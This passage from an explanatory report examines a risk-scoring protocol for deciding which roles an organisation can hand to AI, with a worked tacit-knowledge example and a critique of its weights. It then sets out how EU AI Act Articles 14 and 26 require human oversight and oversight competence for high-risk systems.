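| 5 | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Score below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |

The final check for a role that passes all five gates is the weighted average of its four risk scores. If the average is 0.60 or more, a person must supervise the AI. Otherwise the organisation can automate the role.

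Tacit knowledge is what people learn from experience and can't fully write down. The second gate scores it as

tacit-knowledge risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability measures how much of the role's judgement someone could write down as rules. Irreversibility measures how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and criticality measures how much damage mistakes would do. All three run from 0 to 1.

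Take a role that needs five years' experience, six months' training and a high level of expert judgement, where only a few people have the knowledge. The protocol caps experience at ten years and training at 24 months, so the raw irreversibility score is

0.4 × 5/10 + 0.4 × 6/24 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50

The lowest possible raw score is 0.10, and rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1 turns 0.50 into 0.44. Mistakes have a high impact and three other tasks depend on the role, which gives a criticality of 0.64. Codifiability is 0.41. The total is

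0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.56

The role passes, but a senior software architect who needs ten years of context and deals mostly with exceptions scores 0.80, so the organisation keeps a human in that role.

One practical advantage of the protocol over a price is that managers must write down who holds the knowledge and how long a replacement would take to train, and an auditor can check this later. But managers can't work out from a score how much to spend on practice, and a role at 0.69 passes while one at 0.71 fails, regardless of how much each would save.

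The weights and thresholds also have little evidence behind them. Researchers at Santander's AI lab agreed on the weights among themselves, and the example roles are stylised profiles, not records of real automation decisions. They acknowledge this and are comparing the protocol with past decisions, but have no results yet. They also haven't measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same ratings. The weights don't always matter, since equal weights would also give the role above about 0.56. But the researchers use the same 0.70 threshold for four very different risks.

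Some of the scoring rules are poorly suited to assessing oversight erosion. A role that managers rate as fully codifiable can't score above 0.60 for tacit knowledge, even if it takes ten years to learn and mistakes are critical. Yet people can lose skills that are fully written down, as the 747 pilots did with navigation. Another rule appears to work in the wrong direction, because it lowers the resilience risk of automating a role by about 0.17 if its staff currently spot new kinds of threat. That could lower a role's score from 0.80 to 0.63, enough to pass the gate, even though the organisation would lose the people who spot threats the AI has never seen.

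The protocol adds 0.03 a year to the tacit-knowledge score to allow for change over time. The role above would reach 0.71 after five years and fail that gate. If it passed the other gates today, the organisation would automate it and review the decision in year five, when the people who held the knowledge might have left. The software doesn't yet make these projections, so a manager would have to make them by hand.

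The protocol also has a warning for processes at least 80% automated by working time. The warning does not apply if regulation requires a person somewhere in the process, but the protocol includes no test of whether that person can still do the job. An organisation that uses the protocol should add a test, done without AI, for every role where a person supervises AI, and treat the scores as a way to choose which roles to study first.

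### What the EU AI Act requires

A legal duty can settle whether to keep a human reviewer, even where an automated checker would be cheaper. The EU AI Act sets such duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppliers must provide them in a way that lets the people in charge understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely.

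For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks. An organisation that has to suspend its AI needs staff who can do the AI's work, or a plan for delaying that work.

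Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Organisations already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. But a reviewer who understands how an AI system works may still be unable to spot a wrong insurance payment.

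Neither article specifies how an organisation should keep its overseers competent once AI does the routine work. They set no minimum amount of practice, no test of unaided performance and no interval for retesting. The duty in Article 26 presumably continues for as long as the organisation uses the system, so an organisation whose overseers had lost the necessary skill could be in breach. But an inspector would struggle to show this without test results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight under Article 14 is effective.

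Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gap. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one for high-risk systems, on quality management for suppliers, and were still working on the others. An organisation whose duties begin in December 2027 has about a year to prepare. If it tests its reviewers now and every six months, it will have at least two sets of results by then and can use them to set its own minimum for practice.
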